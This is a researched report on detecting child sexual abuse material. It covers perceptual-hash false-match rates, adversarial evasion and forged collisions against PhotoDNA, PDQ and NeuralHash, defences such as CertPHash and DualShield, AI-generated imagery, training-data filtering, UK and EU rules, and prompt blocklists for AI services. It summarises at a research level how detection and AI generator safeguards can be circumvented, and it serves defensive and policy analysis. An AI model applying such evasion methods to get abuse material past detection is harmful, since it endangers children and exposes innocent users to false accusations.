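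Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report a much larger discrepancy. They compare the claimed rate of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with observed and projected rates of between 10⁻³ and more than 10⁻¹. However, the observed and projected rates are the share of images in a collection that falsely match at least one other image in it. That share rises as the collection grows, so it is not a rate per pair or a rate per upload against a fixed list.

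### False matches at scale

A rate per pair can be turned into a forecast for a whole service. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel express it as an effective hash length, n′. This is the number of bits that an ideal hash, with even and independent bits, would need in order to produce as many false matches as the real one. Two random n′-bit hashes are identical with probability 2^(−n′), which gives

**expected false matches = uploads × list size × 2^(−n′).**

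To find n′ for PhotoDNA, the researchers excluded near-duplicates, leaving 197,970 photos and about 19.6 billion pairs. At a threshold of 150, one false match in 19.6 billion is a rate of roughly 2^(−34.2), so n′ is 34.2. This means the 1,152-bit hash separates images of faces about as well as an ideal 34.2-bit hash. At a threshold of 175, n′ falls to 29.2.

Checking a billion face photos against a list of 3 million entries takes 3 × 10¹⁵ comparisons. At n′ = 34.2, this gives about 150,000 false matches, or one for every 6,600 photos. At n′ = 29.2, it gives about 4.9 million.

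The first result is based on a single false match, which is reasonably consistent with a true average of 0.025 to 5.6 false matches in such a test. The forecast could therefore be anywhere from about 4,000 to 850,000. The second result is more reliable because it is based on 32 false matches.

Figures from Microsoft suggest that the formula greatly overstates the number of false matches in ordinary traffic. The company told the European Commission that it had processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as CSAM. With n′ = 34.2 and a list of 3 million, the formula predicts about 1.5 million false matches, more than 50 times the total Microsoft identified, which includes correct matches.

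There are several possible reasons. Most images people send are not frontal portraits, and the entries on an abuse list are not celebrity portraits. Microsoft may use a stricter threshold or a shorter list. The 26,000 may also exclude false matches that reviewers had already rejected, which would make the comparison less informative. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel call their dataset a starting point, not a definitive model of real-world data. The form of the calculation does carry over to other services, where false matches also rise in proportion to both the number of uploads and the length of the list.

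### What happens after a match

A false match harms someone only if the service acts on it, and services have ways to catch mistakes first. Apple planned to wait for several matches from the same account, which its engineers publicly said would be around 30. The company put the chance of wrongly identifying a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

The protection from a 30-match threshold depends on how many photos the account holds. For NeuralHash on sharp face photos, n′ is 30.7, so about 1.7 photos in 1,000 would falsely match a list of 3 million similar entries. A person with 1,000 such photos would have about a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of reaching 30 false matches. With 10,000 photos, the expected number of false matches is 17, and the chance rises to roughly 1 in 300.

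Both figures assume that false matches occur independently, which is probably wrong because people take many nearly identical pictures, and if one resembles a listed image, the others may too. On the other hand, few private collections consist of studio-like portraits, and Apple planned to have human reviewers check an account before reporting it.

Human review works well against this kind of error, since a reviewer can see at once that an ordinary portrait is not an abuse image. Google told the Commission that reviewers did not confirm 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.5%, and 18 of 1,576 the year before. The main drawback is the work involved. If a service received a billion face photos a day and 150,000 matched falsely, it would need 150 people, each checking 1,000 images a day, just to review the false matches.

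Some services don't have a person review every match. Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) describes daily audits of samples and an alert when many matches cluster. The alert is useful because one wrong entry on the list, or a popular picture that happens to resemble an entry, can cause many false matches in a short time.

Users can also appeal. In 2024 Meta acted on about 1.5 million images and videos in private message threads that included a user in the EU. Users appealed about 76,900 of these actions (5%), and Meta reversed about 1,800. Meta reports this as an overturn rate of 0.12%, down from 0.32% in 2023. The true error rate could be higher, because some wrongly accused users may not have appealed.

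Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's 0.12% as in line with their own estimates, but Meta divides by the items it acted on, while the researchers divide by all the images in a collection. Meta did not report how many items it scanned, so nobody outside the company can work out how often an innocent picture matches.

Users can appeal only after the harm has begun. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that users may lose access to their accounts and personal data while they wait for a decision, and that their reputations may suffer even if the service later restores everything. They cite a New York Times report about a father whom Google flagged over photos of his young son. According to AI and Faith, he had sent a picture of the boy's genitals to a telehealth provider from an Android phone in 2021.

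This documented wrongful flag was almost certainly not a false hash match. The father had only just taken the picture, so it could not have been on a list. A classifier that looks for new abuse images is the more likely cause. A reviewer would also have found the picture harder to dismiss than a mismatched portrait, because it showed a naked child and only the circumstances made it innocent.

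## Deliberate changes that defeat perceptual hashes, and the repairs

The image-hash tests described so far involved no attacker. Someone who wants to evade or force a match can look for an alteration that changes the hash a lot but viewers will hardly notice.

### Why a tolerant hash can be evaded

Suppose a listed photo fades into an unrelated one in a thousand small steps. Its PDQ hash starts 0 bits away from the list entry and ends about 128 bits away, which is the expected distance between the 256-bit hashes of two unrelated pictures. If the threshold is 30, the photo stops matching when the distance passes 30. Every hash that changes gradually has a boundary like this. A looser threshold moves the boundary further out but can't remove it, unless the system flags everything. The hash's resistance to evasion depends on how different the picture looks when it crosses that boundary.

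Fading a photo prevents a match only after an obvious change, but other edits can do so with much smaller changes. A photo of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, which PDQ reduces to 256 bits. Viewers and hash functions respond to different combinations of those values, so some changes affect the hash far more than the appearance. Anyone who can work out how much of such a change is needed to prevent a match can evade detection with little visible damage to the photo.

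Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* explains that evasion and forced collisions depend on opposite properties of the hash. Evading a cryptographic hash is trivial, but forging a match with one is practically impossible. A perceptual hash changes gradually as the image changes, which makes evasion harder but forgery easier, because an attacker can tell whether a change has brought the hash closer to its target.

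### Two estimates of an outsider's chances

Researchers disagree about how well deliberate changes to an image defeat perceptual hashes when the attacker can run the hash function but doesn't know how it works inside. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2022) reports that attacks on five functions, including PDQ, succeeded on more than 99.9% of images. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) concludes from its tests that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are all notably robust. PDQ is the only function in both studies.

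| | Jain and colleagues | Madden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hash look-ups per image | No fixed limit | At most 5,000 |
| Distortion | Grew until the attack succeeded | Below 0.1 |
| What counted as success on PDQ | Hash beyond the threshold, set between 30 and 90 bits | At least 30% of bits changed (77 of 256) |
| Success on PDQ | Practically 100%; 73.3% with distortion up to 0.10 and a threshold of 90 | At most 1% |

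Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A distortion of 0.1 is about 25 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale.

The number of look-ups seems to explain most of the gap. At the same distortion of 0.10, Jain and colleagues succeeded on 73.3% of images, even though they had to move the hash further (90 bits instead of 77). According to Madden and colleagues, that result took up to 8 million look-ups per image. The two studies also used different attack methods, so the comparison isn't exact.

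Whether 5,000 look-ups is a realistic limit depends on where the function runs. On the attacker's own computer, a million look-ups need only computing time. A remote service could notice someone submitting thousands of versions of one picture, and it has no need to reveal the hash. Both studies gave the attacker the hash after every look-up, so neither tested an outsider who sees only whether an upload goes through.

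The requirement to change 30% of the bits makes the functions look more robust than they would be in use. Madden and colleagues chose it because most pairs of different images are at least that far apart, but an evader only needs a hash beyond the matching threshold. Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, report that PDQ's designers consider a distance of 30 bits or less, about 12%, good evidence of a match. When Madden and colleagues required only 10% of the bits to change, their best attack succeeded on 64% of images for PDQ, 99% for NeuralHash and 100% for PhotoDNA. When they required 20%, success on PDQ fell to 10% of images. A service that uses PDQ with a threshold of 30 bits should therefore expect the attack to succeed on between 10% and 64% of images, probably closer to 64%.

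Even at 30%, the best attack succeeded on 28% of images for NeuralHash and 92% for PhotoDNA, which hardly supports the paper's general conclusion. The PhotoDNA figure is hard to interpret because the paper counts changed bits, while services usually compare PhotoDNA hashes by the Euclidean distance between their 144 numbers. If every number rose by 3, about 37% of the bits would change on average, but the Euclidean distance would be 36, far below the usual test threshold of 150, so some of the attacks counted as successes may not have evaded detection.

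It's also unclear how visible these changes are. Jain and colleagues call most changes of up to 0.10 imperceptible. *Double Down on Defense* found that changes of almost exactly that size degraded the picture badly, with a structural similarity score of 0.33 (identical pictures score 1). Both descriptions may be accurate for their own pictures, because visibility depends on the kind of change as well as its size.

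### Secrecy on servers and on users' devices

Madden and colleagues left out white-box attacks, which exploit a function's inner workings, because companies keep their functions secret. Secrecy no longer protects PhotoDNA, the most widely used function, from these attacks. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) describes a function that gave the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images.

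When a company runs PhotoDNA on its own servers, someone with a copy of the function can measure how far a change moves the hash, but still can't see whether the original is on the list, which threshold the service uses or whether the upload set off an alert. A failed attempt may lead to a police report instead of an error message. The service can also add a check that outsiders can't test against, such as a classifier or another hash function. Jain and colleagues would reply that hiding the threshold helps little, since an attacker can estimate a plausible one and their attack worked even with very loose thresholds. Moving the hash further takes more distortion, however, so an evader who is unsure of the threshold has to accept more distortion to be safe.

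A hash function is harder to keep secret when it runs on users' devices, and someone reverse-engineered Apple's NeuralHash in 2021. The list and the match result are easier to hide than the function. Apple's design encrypted the list with a key that only Apple knew, and kept a second hash function secret on its servers. But as Educated Guesswork notes, anyone who has a listed image can compute its hash, so some entries will become known. Trying harder to conceal the function would also have undercut Apple's promise that outsiders could verify the system.

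According to Educated Guesswork, evasion was not much of a concern in Apple's case, because anyone who wanted to avoid the scan could turn off photo uploads to iCloud. That argument doesn't apply to compulsory scanning in encrypted messaging apps, where people with something to hide have a stronger reason to alter their pictures because they can't opt out.

Governments are still deciding whether to require such scanning. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ofcom said in November it has no power under the Online Safety Act to regulate devices. Another part of the Act lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find CSAM, including in private messages, but Ofcom has not announced any accredited tools. Meanwhile, it is extending server-side hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom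 tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

The dispute is sharper in the European Union. *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), an open letter with 594 signatories on 1 December, argues that all widely deployed perceptual hashes are easy to circumvent and that no viable alternative exists. Preneel, who co-wrote both of the critical PhotoDNA papers, is one of its press contacts. Security.NL's *Nederlandse organisaties starten campagne voor invoering van chatcontrole* (2026) describes a campaign by four child-protection groups that want companies to check every image users exchange, including in encrypted messages. The groups argue that existing technology can do this while preserving encryption. Even if they are right about privacy, that doesn't rebut the evidence that perceptual hashes can be evaded.

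### Forced collisions and innocent people

An attacker can use a forced collision to get an innocent person flagged. The attacker sends the victim a harmless-looking picture altered so that its hash matches one on the list, and the service finds a match when the victim keeps or uploads it. Yang and colleagues, who designed a more robust hash function discussed below, mention that attackers could also overload a service with false matches.

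Forging a match is harder than evading one, because the attacker must know the hash of at least one listed item and change an image until its hash is close to that one. In black-box tests by Madden and colleagues, no attempt produced a hash within 10% of the target's bits in 5,000 look-ups. Knowing how the hash function works makes forgery much easier, so PhotoDNA's loss of secrecy matters for forgery as well as evasion.

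The usual reply is that a match alone should never lead to a report. Educated Guesswork lists three safeguards in Apple's plan: a hidden list, a second hash that a picture also had to match, and human review. The second hash helps only if its collisions are independent of those of the first. For example, a second hash computed from the first instead of from the picture would give values that look unrelated, but every forged match on the first would also match on the second.

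Human review is the strongest of these safeguards, because a forged picture still looks harmless to a reviewer. But reviewers have limited time, and an attacker who can produce forgeries with little effort can fill their queue. The open letter warns, without giving a calculation, that attacks could generate false accusations against hundreds of thousands of users. The number of people harmed would depend mainly on whether services act before anyone has reviewed the pictures.

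That will matter more in Britain if Parliament approves a rule requiring platforms, from February 2027, to permanently ban adults found to be sharing CSAM. Martin reports that there will be exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report unwanted images, in case someone sends real abuse images to harass the recipient. Repairing the hash function can't prevent that kind of harassment, because the match would be correct.

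### Looser thresholds, longer hashes and several hashes

The simplest repair is to loosen the threshold. Jain and colleagues estimated what this would cost a service the size of WhatsApp, with 4.5 billion images a day and a list of 100,000 entries. For PDQ, their estimates were:

| PDQ threshold (bits out of 256) | Wrong flags per day |
|---|---|
| 30 | 5 million |
| 70 | 7 million |
| 85 | 135 million |
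| 90 | 1.6 billion |

The figure of 5 million is probably too high. Four of the five functions gave about the same number at their strictest setting, which would be unlikely if their errors were independent. Duplicates in ImageNet, the photo collection used for the test, would explain the agreement, since the study assumed there were none. The steep rise after 70 is more likely to be real. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) similarly found that a PDQ threshold of about 83 bits wrongly flagged 1% of images.

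These figures suggest that a moderate increase in PDQ's threshold, from 30 to 70, could be worthwhile against some attackers. Judging by Madden and colleagues' results, it would cut the success rate of an attacker with 5,000 look-ups from as much as 64% to less than 10%. It would also add about 2 million wrong flags a day for a list of 100,000 entries, and perhaps 60 million for a list of 3 million. It would help much less against a patient attacker with no limit on look-ups.

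Adding altered copies to the list doesn't help much either. Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures, and the hashes of these versions were about the threshold distance apart, so an entry for one version would often fail to match another. Waiting for several matches before flagging an account, as Apple planned, also protects evaders. In a simple model where 100 of an offender's 1,000 images were altered illegal pictures, offenders and innocent users were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches.

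Longer hashes can distinguish different pictures better, so a service can loosen its matching threshold with fewer false matches. They also reveal more about the picture. Madden and colleagues trained a network to rebuild pictures from their hashes. It had some success with faces, but only from PhotoDNA's long hashes, and the rebuilt faces were too vague to identify anyone. The method failed on more varied pictures. The loss of privacy may therefore be modest, but a service that switches to a longer hash must also obtain a new list of hashes.

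Using several hash functions can reduce either evasion or false matches, depending on how many of them must match before an image is flagged. Suppose two functions each miss 20% of altered copies and wrongly flag 1 image in 100,000, and that their errors are independent. If a match on either one is enough, the service misses 4% of altered copies and wrongly flags about 2 images in 100,000. If both must match, wrong flags fall to 1 in 10 billion, but misses rise to 36%. A service would choose the first rule if it were more worried about evasion, and the second if it were more worried about forged matches. An attacker who knows both functions can try to evade both at once, so the real gain against evasion would be smaller.

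### CertPHash: training a hash with a guarantee

All these repairs leave the hash function as it is. *CertPHash* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a neural network trained to imitate the hashes of an existing function such as PhotoDNA. Three additional terms in the training objective shape how the network behaves under attack. One penalises the largest change in the hash that a small alteration to a picture could cause. Another penalises cases where an attacker could bring the hashes of different pictures close together. The third keeps the calculated bounds stable so that training works.

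After training, a verification program calculates the range of hashes that could result if every colour value in a picture changed by up to a set amount. If the whole range lies within the matching threshold, no alteration within that limit can evade the match, even one made by a method not yet invented.

The program certified 100% of the test photos against changes of up to 8 steps out of 255 in every colour value. For a network trained more conventionally, on attacked images, it certified 0.01%. Yang and colleagues also attacked the network with the 100% result, using changes larger than the certificate covers. Evasion succeeded on 1% of photos, compared with 89% for a network without robust training.

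The photos in these tests measured only 64 by 64 pixels. The certificate against forced collisions covered 95% of images, but only images of handwritten digits, because the calculation was too demanding for larger networks. Yang and colleagues also report that CertPHash recognised ordinary edited copies better than PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash did. But the version they compared was trained to withstand changes of only 1 step, and when tested at 8 steps it had a certificate for about 80% of photos, not 100%.

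Later tests in *Double Down on Defense* found that, with a threshold of 20% of bits, the CertPHash version based on PDQ matched every pair of unrelated pictures, which made it hard to evade but useless. The version based on PhotoDNA matched 5.9% of unrelated pairs. Yang and colleagues trained their PDQ version on handwritten digits, which may be why it failed on photographs.

### DualShield: hardening and smoothing

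*Double Down on Defense*, from August 2026, proposes a repair called DualShield that needs no new hash function. It has two parts.

In reference hardening, the platform alters an image before publishing it. It changes each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255, choosing the changes so that edited copies will match by a wide margin while unrelated pictures stay outside the threshold. The platform publishes only this version and uses it as the reference, so anyone who later tries to evade the match has to start from a picture whose hash is already far from the boundary.

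Randomised smoothing runs when someone uploads a picture. The system adds random noise to the upload and the reference, compares their hashes, repeats this thousands of times with fresh noise, and takes the majority result. A change that barely prevents a match in a single comparison will usually fail to prevent one in most of the noisy comparisons.

Smoothing also provides a guarantee. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy comparisons that match, or more precisely a cautious lower estimate of that share. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If an attacker changes the upload by a total amount r, the share that matches can't fall below

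Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The majority still says "match" as long as this is above one half, which is true whenever r is smaller than

**R = σΦ⁻¹(p).**

With σ = 0.10 and p = 0.90, R is 0.128. The tests used 5,000 comparisons per pair at 99.9% confidence. If all 5,000 match, the cautious estimate of p is 0.9986, which limits R to 0.2993. Seven of the eight hashes tested averaged exactly this radius, so the figure reflects the number of comparisons more than the quality of the hashes. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit only to about 0.36.

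A radius of 0.3 is very small. The paper measures it as the square root of the summed squared changes over all 786,432 colour values of a 512-by-512 picture, with each value between 0 and 1. Spread evenly, a change of that size moves each value by less than a tenth of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Stored pictures normally change in whole steps, so an attacker could instead change about 5,800 values, or 0.7% of them, by one step each. CertPHash's certificate allowed a change of 8 steps in every value, though on much smaller pictures.

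DualShield's measured resistance goes far beyond its certificate. Across eight learned hashes (those based on neural networks), average white-box success fell from 98.6% to 11.8%, and black-box success from 20.6% to 1.3%. The black-box attacker had at most 1,500 look-ups. The white-box averages depend strongly on the size of the change:

| Average change per colour value | No defence | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening |
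|---|---|---|---|
| About 12 steps | 95.9% | 25.5% | 0.09% |
| About 26 steps | 99.9% | 45.1% | 4.6% |
| About 52 steps | 100% | 60.8% | 30.8% |

Even the smallest of these changes is more than 130 times the certified radius. For changes between those two sizes, only test results support DualShield, and the paper acknowledges that stronger attacks may succeed more often. DINOHash, one of the hashes tested, gives reason for caution because it was trained to resist adversarial changes, yet without DualShield the white-box attack defeated it every time. The averages also include the CertPHash version that matches everything. Excluding that version, DualShield's white-box average is 13.5%.

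The protection has drawbacks. Hardening left visible differences in texture for some hashes, although the paper describes the changes as imperceptible. Some hashes also became worse at recognising ordinary edited copies. SSCD, a hash designed to find copied images, worsened most, missing 23.6% of these copies instead of 0.5%. Thousands of comparisons per pair are also far too many for searching millions of entries, so a service would need a faster method to pick out likely matches first, and an evader might get past that method instead.

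DualShield works only with learned hashes, so it can't repair PhotoDNA or PDQ. Jiang, Sun and colleagues developed a separate repair, *RD-PHash*, for hash functions like PDQ. It did better than CertPHash in their tests but doesn't yet offer a formal guarantee.

The greater limitation for known-bad lists is that images must be hardened before publication. Hardening comes too late for an abuse image already in circulation, because the copies people share are unprotected. Smoothing would still be possible, but alone it lowered white-box attack success only to 43.8% and black-box attack success from 20.6% to 18.0%. It also needs the reference picture or hashes of many noisy versions of it, and most shared lists hold only one hash per picture.

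Hardening suits organisations that control the first copy of an image. A photographer or news agency could use it to trace altered copies. In principle, the operator of an AI image generator could harden every picture before delivering it. If someone later reported a picture as abusive, the operator could add its hash to a known-bad list, and that hash would already be difficult to evade.

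## New and AI-generated images that no list contains

A new abusive image can get past a hash list without being altered. Image generators produce pictures that did not exist before, so nobody can have listed them. Their hashes will normally be far from every entry, and the matcher will correctly find no match. More robust hash functions don't help, because they make altered copies easier to recognise, and a new image isn't a copy.

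New images lower the share of harmful items that are already on the list. The illustrative defence in the first section stopped 432 of 1,000 harmful items when 60% of the scanned items were on its list. If offenders add another 1,000 items, all newly generated, the listed share falls to 30%. The defence still stops 432 items, but out of 2,000, so its success rate drops from 43% to about 22%. A platform that counts only its matches would not see this drop.

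This limit is older than AI, since cameras also produce new abuse images. Generators make it worse because they can produce images much faster than people can find, assess and list them.

### Copies of a generated image

Once an assessor has confirmed a generated image and added its hash to a list, matching works on it as it does on a photograph. How much the listing achieves depends on how often people share that particular picture. If people try to share an image n times in total, and it goes onto the list after the first k, matching can stop at most

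(n − k) / n

of those attempts. For an image shared 1,000 times and listed after the 50th, that is 95%. For one shared three times and listed after the second, it is a third. An image that its maker never shares will probably never reach a list, and listing it would stop nothing.

Lists are therefore most useful against generated images that circulate widely, which can include sexual fakes of real children. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) describes Report Remove, a British service that works to stop explicit images of children from spreading online. When a child reports a fake early, k is lower. In 2026, children had already sent the service 420 reports of pictures they believed were faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

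A list entry covers one picture and its close copies. Perceptual hashes don't identify what a picture shows, so the entry doesn't cover other pictures that the same generator makes of the same child or scene.

Old list entries may now help rebut the "deepfake defence", which IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes as offenders claiming that genuine evidence of abuse came from a generator. That claim is hard to sustain if the picture matches an entry that predates realistic image generators.

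### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025. That is about 2.8 times the average rate for 2025. The 2026 figure covers only still images, so it can't be compared with the 2025 total of 8,029, which includes videos.

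These figures measure what analysts found and assessed, which depends partly on where they looked and how much time they had. A single large collection can raise a year's count. The figures exclude images that people generate and keep at home.

The count probably also misses some generated images that analysts do see. According to IWF, much of this material imitates amateur photography, and analysts often recognise it as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. They may therefore record a realistic picture of an unfamiliar child as a photograph. This error matters little for the hash list, which can hold both kinds, but it can mislead the police. *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Koltermann, 2026) mentions that investigators may waste effort trying to identify children who don't exist.

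The rise is so steep, especially for videos, that changes in search effort probably do not explain all of it. But AI material was still a small part of the IWF's work in 2025. The 8,029 items equal about 2.5% of the 317,101 hashes the IWF added to its list that year. As far as its analysts can tell, most of the abuse material they deal with is still the kind that lists were built for.

### Cleaning training data

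AI developers use hash lists at two main points. They can check images that users upload, as OpenAI does, which catches people who bring known abuse images to the service but has no effect on what the model can generate. They can also check training data and delete matching images before training.

Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, cite LAION-5B as a prominent example of dataset cleaning that relied on hashes of known CSAM and on keyword matching. Keyword matching can catch an unlisted image if its caption contains a flagged term, but an unlisted image with a harmless caption passes both checks.

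Even a complete list would not solve the problem, because image generators can combine things they learned separately. A model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to combine the two without having seen an abuse image. The non-profits Thorn and All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any training set that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta, Google and many other companies have pledged to follow the non-profits' recommendations.

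Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing pictures of children from training data works. They compared more than 20 automated ways of finding these pictures, including keyword searches of captions, models that answer questions about an image, and software that estimates age from faces. The best method found 94% of the pictures. If 5% of a billion training images showed children, it would miss 3 million. The most accurate methods were also expensive to run.

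The researchers then trained image generators on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for CSAM. Filtering made these pictures somewhat harder to produce, but a determined user needed only a few more attempts. The paper concludes that current filtering gives limited protection to closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, and none to open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Further training can restore what the filter removed, even if the filter was perfect.

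A small increase in the number of attempts may help a hosted service more than it seems, because each attempt gives the company's other checks another chance to detect the user. Nobody monitors the attempts of someone who runs a downloaded model at home.

Filtering also affected harmless images. The filtered models were worse at producing playgrounds, and when prompted for a "mother" they drew noticeably older women. A developer who filters therefore gives up some of the model's usefulness for a modest gain in safety.

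The stand-in task, adding glasses to a child's face, differs from producing real abuse material, so there is some doubt about how closely these results apply to it. Companies could resolve part of that doubt by publishing their own tests. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they have adopted or how well they work.

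### Classifiers for unseen images

To find an abuse image that nobody has listed, a platform needs a classifier. Developers train the classifier on images that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. It then scores each new image, and the platform flags any that score above a threshold.

Few organisations may lawfully hold the abuse images needed for this training. A developer without access to them can instead check separately whether a picture shows someone under 18 and whether it shows sexually explicit conduct. Creţu and colleagues warn that sexually explicit conduct is hard to define and therefore hard to filter for. Both checks must also succeed to catch an abuse image. If one model recognises 94% of children and another recognises 95% of sexual content, and their errors are independent, together they catch about 89% of abuse images. The 94% figure may be optimistic for uploads,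 because captions helped detection in the study and many uploads have none.

Wrong flags are the larger problem for a platform, because new abuse images are a tiny fraction of what people upload. Let π be the share of images that are abusive, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

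Suppose a platform receives 10 million images a day, of which 100 are new abuse images, and its classifier catches 90 of them. The results depend almost entirely on f:

| Harmless images wrongly flagged | Wrong flags per day | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.001% | 100 | about 1 in 2 |

The figures are hypothetical, but the first row is plausible, since Farid's 2019 testimony used the example of a classifier that was wrong about one image in ten. Even a classifier that wrongly flags one harmless image in 100,000 would produce as many wrong flags as there are new abuse images. By contrast, Google's reviewers confirmed all but 0.5% of the items that its hash matching flagged in 2024.

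Each flag from a classifier also takes more work to check than a hash match. After a hash match, the reviewer only needs to confirm that the picture is the one already assessed and listed. When a classifier flags a new picture, the reviewer has to assess it from scratch, including whether the person is under 18 and whether the context is innocent. That judgment can go wrong, as it did when a father lost access to his account over a medical photo of his son.

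British reviewers don't need to decide whether a realistic abuse image came from a camera or a generator, because both are illegal in Britain. The distinction can matter elsewhere, because countries treat fictional depictions differently.

Classifiers and lists work best in sequence. Once a person has confirmed an image that a classifier flagged and added its hash to a list, matching can detect copies, and fewer people have to look at the image again.

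### Ofcom's rules of November 2026

British regulation is moving from known images towards previously unseen ones. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stronger rules under the Online Safety Act. Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children* attributes them to the growing prevalence of CSAM, enabled by AI. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

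The rules extend hash matching by requiring pornography sites to use it to find CSAM and other platforms to use it against terrorist material as well. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) presents the ability to remove a match "without anyone having to see it first" as an advantage. Skipping human review is reasonable when the entry is verified and the threshold is strict, but that review is the best protection against forced collisions.

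Large platforms will also have to look for CSAM that nobody has seen or fingerprinted before, but only in content that users share publicly. A newly generated image sent in a private message is therefore not covered. Martin reports that for encrypted chats, the guidance lets platforms judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a British police report supports. Ofcom acknowledged that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy".

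Ofcom had also planned to require automatic detection of fraud, but dropped this because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in detection tools for CSAM images. Platforms may not refuse to use the tools merely because they are expensive or require a redesign, but are exempt where a measure would "materially compromise the security" of the service.

The rules don't require scanning on users' devices, which Ofcom says it has no power to regulate. Ofcom's separate power to order the use of accredited software depends on government accuracy standards that came into force only in September 2026.

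### The European dispute over new material

In the European Union, the permission for platforms to voluntarily scan private messages lapsed on 3 April 2026. Several companies said they would continue voluntary action in the meantime, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). In July the EU restored the permission until 3 April 2028, which for now resolves the legal uncertainty that Sexton complained about in June.

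The renewed permission doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) names WhatsApp and Signal among the exempt apps. According to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), the exemption comes from an amendment covering messages to which such encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be applied" appear to rule out scanning a message on the user's device just before it is encrypted.

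Negotiators are still working on permanent rules, and one of their main disagreements is whether platforms may search for new material. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, according to which at least nine governments want to let platforms search voluntarily for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online intending to abuse them. Several others support searches for known and new images, and some for known images only. The European Parliament also wants to limit searches to known images, and to allow them only against specific users and with prior approval. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reports that Parliament insists on a judge's permission, while the Commission and the member states disagree.

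If Parliament prevails, platforms will not be able to search private messages for a newly generated abuse image until someone has found it elsewhere and listed it. The same will apply to a new photograph, which may show a child who is still being abused. This is the best reason for allowing classifiers. The strongest objection is that searching everyone's messages for something so rare would expose many innocent private pictures to reviewers. A representative of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German civil-liberties group, points out that the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning reaches no clear conclusion on whether mass scanning is proportionate.

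The two sides are closer on encryption, and have provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent rules too, although this could change before the final text. The next round of talks, on 8 December, is meant to be the last, but Reuter (2026) reported on 2 December in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that important points were still open. If the talks fail, the temporary permission will stay in force until April 2028.

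## Blocklisted words and prompts

An AI service can also check the user's prompt to block a harmful picture or answer before generating it. The simplest check looks for forbidden words. It doesn't need an earlier copy of the output, so it can stop a picture that no hash list contains. But it depends on the wording of the prompt, and people can word the same request in many ways.

### How a prompt filter works

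A basic filter takes four steps:

1. **Normalise.** The software converts the text to a standard form. It may make every letter lower case, remove extra spaces and replace unusual characters with the ordinary letters they resemble.
2. **Split.** It divides the text into words or short phrases. A filter that skips this step and looks for the letters "kill" anywhere will also flag "skill".
3. **Compare.** It checks the pieces, or the whole text, against the list.
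4. **Act.** After a match, the service may refuse the request, rewrite it, pass it to a less capable model or send it to a human reviewer.

Normalising text and splitting it into words can cause mistakes. Removing accents turns the Spanish word "año" (year) into "ano" (anus). Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so the software may split the text in the wrong places.

The simplest blocklist is a plain word list, where a prompt matches if it contains any entry. A pattern rule covers a family of expressions, such as "kill" with any ending, or two words that appear close together. It can also include exceptions. Programmers often ask how to "kill a process", which means stopping a program, and a rule can let that phrase through. Somebody has to think of each exception, though, and check that it doesn't also let harmful requests through.

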